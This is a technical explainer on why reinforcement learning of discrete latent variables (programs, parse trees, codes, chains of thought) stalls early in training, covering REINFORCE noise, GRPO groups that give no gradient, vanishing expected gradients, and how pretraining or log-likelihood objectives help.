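# Training discrete latent variables with reinforcement learning: why the start is unstable, and how pretraining and relaxation help

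## Discrete latent variables and the policy gradient

A latent variable is a quantity that a model computes between input and output and that has no labels in the training data. A discrete latent variable takes its value from a finite set, such as the possible steps of a small program or the possible grammatical trees of a sentence. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. This method requires small changes to have small effects, and a choice from a finite set does not meet that requirement.

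Reinforcement learning can train a network with discrete latent variables. The network makes its choices at random, a scoring rule grades the final output, and training raises the probability of the choices that scored well. In *Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches*, Liu, Lu and Mou (2023) describe reinforcement learning as high in variance, especially at the beginning of training, and use pretraining and continuous approximations to get it started.

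### A table question with a hidden program

*Coupling Distributed and Symbolic Execution for Natural Language Queries* (Mou, Lu and colleagues, 2016) uses a toy table as an example. The table has one row for each Olympic Games, and its columns include the host city, the size of the host country (Area) and the length of the games (Duration). Beijing has the largest Area, 350, and a Duration of 25. London has the second largest Area, 300, and a Duration of 35.

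The question is how long the games in the largest host country lasted. The operation `argmax` on the Area column selects the Beijing row, and `select_value` on the Duration column then returns 25. The training data contain the question, the table and the number 25, but not the two operations, because writing correct programs for thousands of questions is expensive and would have to be repeated for another dataset.

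The other four operators pick a row that the question mentions, find a minimum, or keep the rows above or below a given value. Each of the six operators takes one column as its argument. The full tables have ten columns, and a program runs for at most four steps. That is enough to answer fairly complicated questions, such as one about the latest games in a country smaller than the country with a GDP of 250.

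The system has three parts. The *policy* is the network that assigns a probability to each possible discrete choice. Here it is a pair of small recurrent networks that start from an encoding of the question and assign probabilities, step by step, to the operators and the columns. The *discrete latent variable*, $z$, is the resulting program. The third part turns $z$ into the final output. For table questions, this part is an ordinary interpreter with no parameters to learn. In most other systems, it is a second neural network, the *downstream network*, which trains at the same time as the policy, so the score of a given choice can change during training.

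The names vary between fields. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the area, uses "encoder" and "downstream model", while work on autoencoders uses "encoder" (or "inference network") and "decoder". The encoder is the policy in both cases.

### Where backpropagation stops

To train the policy by backpropagation, one would multiply two derivatives, how the error changes with $z$ and how $z$ changes with the policy's parameters $\theta$. The second of these gives no useful training signal when $z$ is discrete. Niculae and colleagues show this with a yes-or-no choice that is 1 if a score $s$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Moving $s$ from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the choice at 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at $s=0$, where the choice jumps and the slope is undefined. Multiplying by a slope of zero makes the whole gradient zero,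 so the policy can't learn from the error.

Drawing the choice at random does not fix this. A computer samples by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and picking the option whose share of that interval contains it. If the number stays the same and the probabilities change slightly, the computer almost always picks the same option.

In the table example, the first derivative, that of the answer with respect to the program, is missing too, because no program lies between `argmax` and `argmin`. A downstream neural network, by contrast, can take a blend of several options as input, and continuous relaxations such as Gumbel-softmax use this.

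### The REINFORCE estimator

The choice itself jumps, but the *probability* of each choice changes smoothly with $\theta$. The objective should therefore be an average over choices. Write $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to $z$ on input $x$, and $R(z)$ for the reward. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}[R(z)]=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,R(z).$$

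For table questions, $R(z)$ is 1 if running the program gives the labelled answer and 0 otherwise, so $J$ is the probability of answering correctly. Its value before training is the initial success probability, $p_0$.

The gradient of $J$ takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_z R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\\
&= \sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\\
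&= \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the reward for a given program does not depend on $\theta$. The second uses the identity $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$. The third only changes the notation, writing the gradient as an average under the policy's own distribution, which we can estimate by sampling. For each sample, we draw a program, run it, and multiply the gradient of its log-probability by its reward.

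This is REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced it for networks with random units. It is a policy gradient method, meaning that it follows an estimated gradient of expected reward.

The estimate is unbiased because each line above is an exact equality, so its average over all the samples the policy might draw equals the true gradient. Suppose the policy has to pick one of ten columns, gives each a probability of 0.1, and earns a reward of 1 for the single correct column. Consider the derivative with respect to the correct column's score, which a softmax converts into a probability. One time in ten, the policy samples the correct column, and the estimate is $1\times(1-0.1)=0.9$. The other nine times, the reward is 0 and so is the estimate. The average is 0.09,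 which matches the exact derivative, $p(1-p)$, although no single sample gives that value. An unbiased estimate can still vary widely between samples, and the true gradient can still be too small to be useful.

The log-probability of a multi-step program is a sum with one term per step, and the same final reward multiplies every term. Williams also treats this case, with a single reward at the end of an episode. This makes credit assignment crude. If three of four steps are right and the fourth makes the answer wrong, none of the four receives any reward.

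The method is widely applicable because it uses only the reward's value and never differentiates it, so the reward could come from a database, a compiler or a human judge. If a downstream network has its own parameters, ordinary backpropagation on the sampled choices gives their gradient.

One more identity is worth having. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and therefore

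$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]=\sum_z\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

We can therefore replace $R(z)$ with $R(z)-b$ without changing the expected gradient, for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled choice. Such a $b$, subtracted from the reward to reduce noise, is called a *baseline*.

### Summing over every choice

With few enough options, sampling is unnecessary. One can evaluate the first line of the derivation directly by running the downstream part once for every possible $z$ and adding up the results. This is called exact marginalisation, and it gives the true gradient with no noise. It requires one evaluation per option, which *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) calls impractical when each evaluation means running a modern neural network.

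When the exact sum is feasible to compute, it can work far better than sampling. Niculae and colleagues report a communication game from work by Correia and colleagues (2020). Two players see the same sixteen images in different orders. The first picks an image and sends one code word from a vocabulary of 256, and the second has to identify the image. Training with the exact sum reached 93.37% success, while the best sampling method, a variant of REINFORCE, reached 55.36%. This is only one game, though, and 256 options is still a small number. In the same experiment, a policy that gives most code words a probability of exactly zero reached 93.35% with only 3.13 evaluations on average. This saving disappears if all the scores are equal, because every code word then keeps some probability and the full sum is needed.

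The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sequential choices. Ten options at each of four steps make $10^4$, or 10,000, combinations, which is already a lot to evaluate for every training example. The table policy picks one of six operators and one of ten columns at each step, so it has 60 options per step and $60^4$, or about 13 million, possible four-step programs. Running all of them on each of the 25,000 training questions would take about 324 billion program runs.

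Summing over trees is even harder, because a sentence of 20 words has 1,767,263,190 binary trees, and each further word multiplies the number by nearly four. Dynamic programming can average over all of them without listing them, but only if the quantity to average splits into contributions from separate parts of the tree. The error of a neural network that reads the whole tree generally does not split this way. For written reasoning, 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow roughly $10^{470}$ different texts. *DVAE++* (Vahdat, Macready and colleagues, 2018) treats summation as practical for a modest number of configurations, and REINFORCE as the more scalable option beyond that, provided its variance is kept down.

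### Trees, codes and chains of thought

Program steps are the first of four main cases. In the second, the policy builds a parse tree, and the downstream network combines the words in the order set by the tree. *Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* (2020) cites work by Yogatama and colleagues (2017) as an example of learning such hidden linguistic structure with the score-function estimator. In the third, a variational autoencoder compresses an image or a document into a short discrete code and reconstructs the original from it. In the fourth, a language model writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

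These systems differ in whether the downstream network can see the input directly. Liu and colleagues allow no connection that bypasses the latent variable, so that the model cannot do the task without putting something meaningful into it. In the general formulation in Niculae and colleagues, the downstream model can read both the input and $z$, as language models normally do, so it could in principle learn to ignore $z$.

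### The evidence lower bound as an expected reward

The autoencoder looks like an odd case for reinforcement learning, because it has no right answer to reward. Its goal is to give high probability to the data. Let $q_\theta(z\mid x)$ be the encoder, $p_\phi(x\mid z)$ the decoder, and $p(z)$ a prior distribution over codes. The quantity to maximise is $\log p(x)=\log\sum_z p(z)\,p_\phi(x\mid z)$, which is again a sum over every possible code. The standard remedy is to maximise a lower bound on it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

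$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta}\big[\log p_\phi(x\mid z)+\log p(z)-\log q_\theta(z\mid x)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the encoder to the ideal distribution over codes given $x$. This divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions, so a better encoder tightens the bound.

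The right-hand side has the same form as $J$, with the encoder as the policy and the bracket as the reward. A code gets a higher reward if the decoder can reconstruct the original from it, if it has high probability under the prior, and if the encoder gave it low probability. Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks*, trained models this way and identified the procedure as an instance of REINFORCE. The reward now depends on $\theta$ through the term $-\log q_\theta$, so the derivation has an extra term, $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta]$. This term is zero by the identity behind baselines, so the formula does not change.

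*Discrete Variational Autoencoding via Policy Search* (Drolet, Al-Hafez et al., 2025) arranges the same terms differently. It uses $\log p_\phi(x\mid z)+\beta\log p(z)$ as the reward and adds $\beta$ times the entropy of the encoder, a measure of how evenly the encoder spreads its probability over codes. With $\beta=1$, this objective is the bound above. Reinforcement learning commonly uses such an entropy bonus to discourage a policy from settling on one action too soon.

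The reward is also less sparse than the one for table questions. A wrong program gets 0 however close it was to being correct, whereas every code gets a graded score, and two random codes will usually get different scores. Those differences may not be informative early in training, when the decoder is also untrained.

Chains of thought can also be treated as discrete latent variables. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes an evaluation of several candidate responses. A second network then reads the prompt, the responses and the evaluation, and scores each response. The reward for the evaluation is the log-probability that these scores assign to the known preference ranking. This objective comes from the evidence lower bound. The same network serves as both the proposal distribution and the prior over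 reasoning, so the last two terms in the bracket cancel, leaving only the expected log-probability of the ranking. A separate proposal network would have to see the ranking, and Lee and colleagues avoid using one partly because it might write spurious justifications to fit the ranking it was given.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) keeps the prior separate. The bound is then a reward for useful reasoning plus a pull towards a fixed earlier distribution. In *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), a single network writes the reasoning and predicts the answer. The reward combines the probabilities the network gives to the tokens of the correct answer, for example by averaging them. This reward also depends on $\theta$, but here the extra gradient term does not vanish, and it trains the network by ordinary backpropagation to predict the answer from the reasoning.

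Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are both common in training such models. SFT trains a language model to imitate written examples, often before reinforcement learning begins. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the others.

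## Sampling noise when the policy starts out random

Gradient variance alone is a poor guide to whether a policy will learn at the start of training. The variance is tiny when almost every sampled gradient is exactly zero, and huge when every sampled gradient is large and the samples point in conflicting directions. The policy can fail to learn in either case, and both can be described as "high variance at the start of training".

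The ratio of noise to signal is a better guide. The signal is the size of the expected gradient, and the noise is the standard deviation of the estimate from one sample. Averaging $N$ independent samples divides the noise by $\sqrt N$ and leaves the signal unchanged. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) uses the inverse, the signal-to-noise ratio, and cites experiments by Roberts and Tedrake (2008) in which that ratio tracked how well policies learned from a fixed number of trials.

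### A reward that almost never comes

Suppose a program has four steps with ten options each, and only one sequence earns a reward of 1. An untrained policy that spreads its probability evenly samples that sequence with probability $p_0=0.1^4=0.0001$.

Consider the correct option's score, or logit, at one step. As in the earlier ten-column example, the REINFORCE estimate of its derivative is 0.9 on a success and 0 otherwise, but a success now requires the whole program to be right. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the whole program is right, and let $a$ be 1 minus the probability of the correct option at this step. Then

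$$\text{signal}=a\,p,\qquad \text{noise}=a\sqrt{p(1-p)},\qquad \frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

At the start, the signal is 0.00009 and the noise is 0.009, about 100 times larger. It takes roughly 10,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, and a million to reduce it to a tenth of that.

Suppose the policy gets each step right 70% of the time. The whole program is then right with probability $0.7^4=0.24$, and the ratio is about 1.8, so three or four samples are enough for the signal to equal the noise. The variance of a single estimate is about 200 times larger than it was at the start, but the estimates are far more useful.

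The result also holds beyond a single logit. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that when only a rare event earns reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of one sample is at most $\sqrt{p_0}$ in every direction of parameter space. They measure noise by the root mean square of the estimate, which is almost the same as the standard deviation here. Reliably getting even the sign of a gradient component right takes on the order of $1/p_0$ samples.

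Early training consists mostly of waiting for a success, which takes $1/p$ samples on average. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) shows that $\log(1/\delta)/p$ samples are enough to reduce the chance of seeing no success to $\delta$. For the four-step program, that chance is 37% after 10,000 samples and 5% after about 30,000. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline barely helps, because the average is only 0.0001.

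Gradient estimates can be noisier relative to the true gradient late in training than at the start. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied control problems with continuous actions and found that this ratio typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the random exploration continues. Something similar happens with 0/1 rewards once training subtracts a baseline. According to *SPEED-RL* (2025), a prompt gives a language model no gradient at a success rate of either 0% or 100%. A weak signal at 100% does little harm, though, since the model already solves the problem.

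### A large loss on every sample

In a variational autoencoder, by contrast, every code gets a graded score, but the scores can be far larger than the differences between them.

An untrained decoder that gives each pixel of a 28 by 28 black-and-white image a probability of one half assigns the image a log-probability of $784\times\ln 0.5\approx-543$. Suppose the latent variable is a single choice between codes A and B, the encoder picks each half the time, and the decoder gives the image a log-probability of −540 under A and −546 under B. For brevity, this example leaves out the other terms of the evidence lower bound.

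The derivative of the log-probability with respect to A's logit is $+0.5$ if the encoder samples A and $-0.5$ if it samples B. The two possible gradient estimates are $-540\times0.5=-270$ and $-546\times(-0.5)=+273$. Their average, 1.5, is the correct gradient and favours A. But a single estimate is off by about 270, and half of the samples push the encoder away from the better code. The noise is 181 times the signal, so it would take an average over about 33,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

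Unlike in the sparse case, a baseline can help a lot. Subtracting −543 from both scores makes both estimates exactly 1.5, so no noise remains. An untrained baseline that outputs 0 removes none of the noise, and one that is wrong by 50 still leaves a noise-to-signal ratio of about 17. The baseline also has to adjust as the decoder learns and its scores shift. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017) write in *REBAR* that without a carefully chosen baseline, the variance of such estimators tends to be too high for them to be useful.

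An untrained decoder also weakens the signal, because it has not yet learned to use the code. If the scores of A and B differed by 0.06 instead of 6, the signal would fall to 0.015 and the ratio would rise to about 18,000.

Models with many latent variables have another source of noise. Tucker and colleagues, for example, trained networks with several layers of 200 random binary units. The basic estimator multiplies every unit's gradient by the same total loss, so changes in the loss caused by other units add noise to each unit's estimate. A constant baseline cannot remove this noise.

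### More steps, but still one reward

In the sparse case, the noise-to-signal ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the policy gets each step right with probability $q$, a program of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $q^T$. The table applies the formula above to an untrained policy with ten options per step and to a policy that gets each step right 70% of the time. "Samples" is the approximate number needed for the signal to equal the noise.

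| Steps | Success at 10% per step | Noise/signal | Samples | Success at 70% per step | Noise/signal | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 8 | $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 | 100 million | 0.058 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 20 | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ | 0.0008 | 35 | 1,250 |

Each extra step multiplies the number of samples the untrained policy needs by ten. With 20 steps, even the 70% policy succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts.

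More steps also make credit assignment (working out which choices deserve the reward) harder, because the single reward at the end does not show which step went wrong. In the four-step example, choosing the correct first option raises the chance of success from 0 to 1 in 1,000, so a failure is almost no evidence of whether the first choice was right. If training subtracts a positive baseline from the reward, a failed program lowers the probability of all the choices in it, including the correct ones. Training can distinguish correct choices from wrong ones only by averaging over many samples, because correct choices are more common among the successes.

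In the table-question system, a random four-step program is correct with probability $7.7\times10^{-8}$. Mou and colleagues sampled 10 programs for each of 25,000 questions, or 250,000 per pass through the data. If every question needed four steps, they would sample a fully correct program about once every 52 passes. Rewards are more frequent, because a random program has about a 1% chance of selecting the right cell of a ten-by-ten table. Most of these rewards are *spurious successes*, in which a wrong program happens to give the right answer.

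With REINFORCE alone, one of three runs still had almost no correct programs after 2,000 passes. The other two took about 200 passes to leave their initial plateau. The best run learned the two simpler question types almost perfectly. On the two harder types, it learned only the last one or two steps and produced the right answer about half the time, without ever finding the whole correct program. It makes sense that the last steps were learned first, because choosing the right column at the end improves the odds of a right answer even if the earlier steps are wrong, whereas a correct early step helps only if the later ones use it properly.

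Steps that don't affect the reward add noise too. Pernot and Retault call them routine steps, and call the fraction of steps that do affect the reward the *decision density*, $\rho$. For example, a coding agent investigating a failing test might run the whole test suite or only that test, with almost no effect on whether it eventually fixes the bug. The expected gradient from a choice that doesn't affect the reward is zero, by the same identity that makes baselines unbiased. But in any one sample, the final reward still multiplies the gradient for that choice, which pushes the choice's probability up or down at random. The variance from these pushes grows in proportion to the number of routine steps.

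The alternative is to score each step separately with a critic, a learned estimate of the expected reward from a given point onwards. A perfect critic gives routine steps a score of zero. Pernot and Retault prove that, under their assumptions, its advantage in signal-to-noise ratio over a single end-of-episode score grows as $1/\sqrt\rho$. They tested this in an artificial maze with a fixed number of doors that mattered and an adjustable number of irrelevant choices. The critic's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 times higher than the single score's when every step mattered, and 17.4 times higher when one step in 51 did.

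The effect on training was much smaller. A second experiment estimated the critic's values from extra simulated episodes. The single-score method needed about twice as many training steps as the method with a critic when one step in 51 mattered, and about the same number when every step mattered. Pernot and Retault ran no tests on real language-model agents. Their analysis shows that errors in the critic bring back the noise from routine steps, which matters at the start of training, when a learned critic is still untrained.

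Rewarding partial progress avoids much of the problem. If each correct step in the four-step example earned a quarter of the reward, the noise-to-signal ratio would fall from 100 to about 4.4, and 19 samples would give as precise an estimate as 10,000 did before. But latent variables have no labels, so it is hard to know which steps are correct. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty for language-model agents by having one agent explore an environment, complete a task and save the intermediate states it reached. A second agent then attempts the task and earns partial reward for reaching the same states.

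### Groups in which every sample fails

In a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, GRPO gives answer $i$ the weight, or advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Implementations add a small constant to $\sigma_r$ to avoid dividing by zero.) If every answer fails, every $r_i$ is 0 and so is $\bar r$. All the advantages are then zero, and so is the gradient from the reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove this for binary rewards, along with the matching result for groups in which every answer succeeds. Other terms in the objective, such as a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model, can still change the parameters, but they carry no information about which answers are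 right.

In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this the cold-start problem for models that answer questions about specialised images. Mou and colleagues' training had the same problem, because they subtracted the mean reward of the 10 programs sampled for each question. If each program had a 1% chance of giving the right answer at the start, all 10 would fail for about 90% of questions.

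If samples are independent, a group of $G$ samples with success rate $p$ gives no gradient with probability $(1-p)^G+p^G$. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu and colleagues calculate that at a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 and 53% of groups of 64 give no gradient. Getting below 5% takes 299 samples per prompt. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) applies the formula to a model whose success rate had dropped to 2% during training, at which 85% of groups of eight would give no gradient. For the four-step program, 99.8% of groups of 16 would give no gradient.

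When a group of 16 contains one success, GRPO gives that success an advantage of about 3.9, compared with −0.26 for each failure. This large weight does not make up for how rarely such groups occur. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the expected learning signal from correctness still shrinks in proportion to the success rate as that rate approaches zero.

Estimates based on the average success rate can understate the share of groups that give no gradient, because some prompts are much harder than others. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO and groups of four answers. If the model had a 25% chance of solving each problem, 32% of groups would give no gradient. In the run they logged, 69% gave none, with 55% all failures and 14.5%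 all successes.

Accuracy improved much more with larger groups in this experiment. Training raised it from 25.5% to 28.4% with groups of four, and to 81.7% with groups of eight. However, the larger groups used more samples, and the two settings also differed in other ways, including the maximum answer length. The untrained model may also have been more capable than 25.5% suggests, since 81.4% of its answers to 200 test problems were correct with random sampling and a limit of 512 tokens. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to give answers in the expected form or length.

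When successes are very rare, larger groups help only because they draw more samples. The probability that a group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, is then about $Gp$. Dividing $N$ samples into groups of $G$ gives $N/G$ groups, so about $Np$ of them are mixed, whatever the value of $G$. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves an upper bound on the signal-to-noise ratio that grows only as $\sqrt G$, so doubling the bound takes four times as many samples per group. If the policy can't produce a correct answer at all, no group size will help.

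Another option is to replace the group's mean with a fixed reference, so that a failure always counts as −1 and a success as +1, and all-fail groups produce a gradient. In the same experiment with groups of four, Nie and colleagues reached 73.8% accuracy this way. But the weakest model they tried, which had almost no success on most of the problems, did not improve. With groups of eight, the method also did slightly worse than the GRPO variant on a harder set of problems.

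The four-step example suggests why this does not solve the cold-start problem. Each failure now lowers the probability of the four options the policy picked, and these updates are nearly random because 9,999 of the 10,000 programs are wrong. The expected gradient keeps the same direction, but the noise-to-signal ratio rises from 100 to about 1,700.

It is also hard to tell a very difficult prompt from an impossible one. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (95% confidence bound). At that rate, about one in six groups of 16 would contain at least one success.

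## Expected gradients that are close to zero

Training can stall even without sampling noise. In the four-step program discussed earlier, each step has ten options and its own logits, and the correct program starts with a probability of 0.0001. Even if we could compute the exact expected gradient at every update, raising that probability to one half would take about 30,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.1. Following the exact gradient of the *logarithm* of the probability would take about 80 updates. Both gradients use the same information about which program is correct, so the delay comes from the objective.

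### Why the gradient shrinks

Consider a single choice with one logit $\theta_a$ per option. Raising $\theta_a$ raises the probability of option $a$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers the probability of every other option $b$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_a}=\pi(a)R(a)-\pi(a)\sum_b\pi(b)R(b)=\pi(a)\,\big(R(a)-J\big).$$

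The derivative for each option is its probability times its advantage over the average reward. If nearly all the likely options earn the same reward, the average is close to that reward, so their advantages are close to zero. A rare, better option has a large advantage but a small probability. Every derivative is therefore small.

Suppose one of ten options is correct and has a probability of 0.001, while the other nine share the rest equally. The derivative of the expected reward is about 0.001 with respect to the correct option's logit and −0.00011 with respect to each of the others. The derivative of the correct option's log-probability with respect to its logit is $1-\pi(a)=0.999$, about a thousand times larger.

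A higher average reward does not make the derivatives larger. If the nine wrong options earned 0.5 instead of 0, the policy would start with an average reward of about 0.5, and all the derivatives would be half as large.

### A bound from the spread of rewards

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extended this argument to models that choose a whole sequence of tokens, each through a softmax. For one input $x$ and rewards between −1 and 1, they proved that

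$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x)\|\le 6L\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}.$$

$L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs for that input. The factor $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits.

The proof splits the outputs into two groups, according to whether their reward is within some distance $c$ of the average:

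1. Outputs further away than $c$ have a total probability of at most $\sigma^2/c^2$, by Chebyshev's inequality. They contribute at most $4L\gamma\sigma^2/c^2$ to the gradient.
2. If we replace the rewards of those outputs with the average, all rewards lie within $c$ of it. No token can then change the expected reward by more than $2c$, and this part of the gradient is at most $2L\gamma c$.
3. Setting $c=\sigma^{2/3}$ makes the two limits $4L\gamma\sigma^{2/3}$ and $2L\gamma\sigma^{2/3}$, which add up to the bound.

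The bound can be far above the true gradient. With a 0/1 reward and a success probability of 0.0001, $\sigma^{2/3}$ is about 0.046, while the gradient is of order 0.0001. However, the bound also covers graded rewards. Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each round of updates can move the policy.

### Classification with exact gradients

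An ordinary language model could fail to learn because the gradient is small or because the estimate of it is noisy. To separate the two causes, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient by checking the reward of every label. They trained a small feedforward network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a ResNet18 on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR10, and a small BERT language model on STS-B, a dataset of sentence pairs rated for similarity. They rounded the ratings to six values.

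First, they pretrained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, five for images and three for sentence pairs, with the extra labels picked at random. They then assigned each example one correct label, which earned a reward of 1, while any other label earned −1. For 90% of examples, the correct label was one of the pretraining labels. For the other 10%, it was not, so nearly every label to which the network gave a high probability earned −1.

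Over 5,000 passes through the data, training on expected reward worked on the first group but failed to reach high reward on the second. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on both. Changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference. The result was the same when wrong labels earned 0.5, so that the second group started with a fairly high reward.

These runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients. Adam did not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, in which examples with larger gradients still dominate. The failure was even more severe with plain stochastic gradient descent.

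### What supervised fine-tuning changed

Razin and colleagues also trained T5-base and GPT-2, two early language models, on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. Three of the datasets, NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen, had many inputs with a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. In NarrativeQA, the model answers questions about a passage, and in ToTTo, it describes a table in one sentence. On both, the untrained model often just continued the input text.

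The table gives the average training reward on each dataset, measured by how closely the output matches a reference text.

| Dataset | Before training | RL alone | SFT alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.493 | 0.537 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.305 | 0.342 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.224 | 0.265 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement by itself. On ToTTo, reinforcement learning added more reward without SFT (0.071) than after it (0.037). The final scores alone therefore don't show that SFT made reinforcement learning work better.

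A shortened SFT phase gives better evidence. On NarrativeQA, a model trained for 40% of the usual SFT steps on 1% of the inputs had a noticeably lower reward than a model trained with full SFT. After reinforcement learning, however, it reached 96% of the reward achieved by full SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The shortened phase had also greatly reduced the number of inputs with almost no spread in reward. It probably made successes easier to sample too, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

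The usual adjustments to reinforcement learning did not help. On NarrativeQA, the default settings gave a score of 0.101. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave between 0.012 and 0.053. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, gave at most 0.077, and adding an entropy bonus gave at most 0.080. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from every input, so inputs with small gradients still have little influence compared with the others. More randomness can increase the spread of rewards, but there are so many possible texts that most of the extra variety is unlikely to be useful.

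Reinforcement learning reached a higher training reward than SFT on translation, dialogue and film reviews, where inputs with almost no spread in reward were less common than on the tasks where it lagged behind.

### How long it takes to escape

Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, calculated how the choice of objective affects the length of a cold start. In their setting, a language model writes a line of reasoning $z$ and then an answer. Let $P$ be the total probability of the labelled answer, summed over all possible reasoning. If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is $P$. They define a family of losses with a setting $q$ between 0 and 1:

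$$\ell_q=\frac{1-P^{1-q}}{1-q},\qquad \nabla_\theta\ell_q=-P^{-q}\,\nabla_\theta P.$$

At $q=0$ the loss is $1-P$, and minimising it maximises expected reward. As $q$ approaches 1, the loss approaches $-\log P$, the usual loss in maximum-likelihood training. For a single example, every $q$ gives a gradient in the same direction, but a higher $q$ amplifies it more when $P$ is small. A higher learning rate cannot do this, because it amplifies the gradients of all examples equally.

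To find the escape time, Lin and Ie assume gradient flow, the limit of very many very small updates, in which the parameters move at the rate $P^{-q}\nabla_\theta P$. Write $p$ for the current value of $P$, and $s=\nabla_\theta\log P$ for the score. Since $\nabla_\theta P=p\,s$, the success probability grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^{-q}\|\nabla_\theta P\|^2=p^{2-q}\|s\|^2.$$

If the size of the score stays roughly constant, the time to go from $p_0$ to a target $\delta$ is proportional to the integral of $u^{-(2-q)}$ from $p_0$ to $\delta$. The integral is $1/p_0-1/\delta$ at $q=0$ and $\log(\delta/p_0)$ at $q=1$. For $0<q<1$, it grows in proportion to $p_0^{-(1-q)}/(1-q)$ as $p_0$ shrinks.

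With expected reward, the first few doublings take most of the time. If $p_0$ is 0.0001 and the score has size 1, the first doubling takes 5,000 units of time, the second takes 2,500, and the third takes 1,250. With log-likelihood, every doubling takes 0.69 units. A reward curve can therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly, even though the training hasn't changed.

The table shows the time to reach a probability of one half in the simplest case, a yes-or-no choice controlled by one logit. With a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is ten updates.

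| $q$ | Time from $p_0=10^{-4}$ | Time from $p_0=10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected reward) | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.25 | 1,300 | 7.5 million |
| 0.5 | 200 | 63,000 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 710 |
| 1 (log-likelihood) | 10 | 22 |

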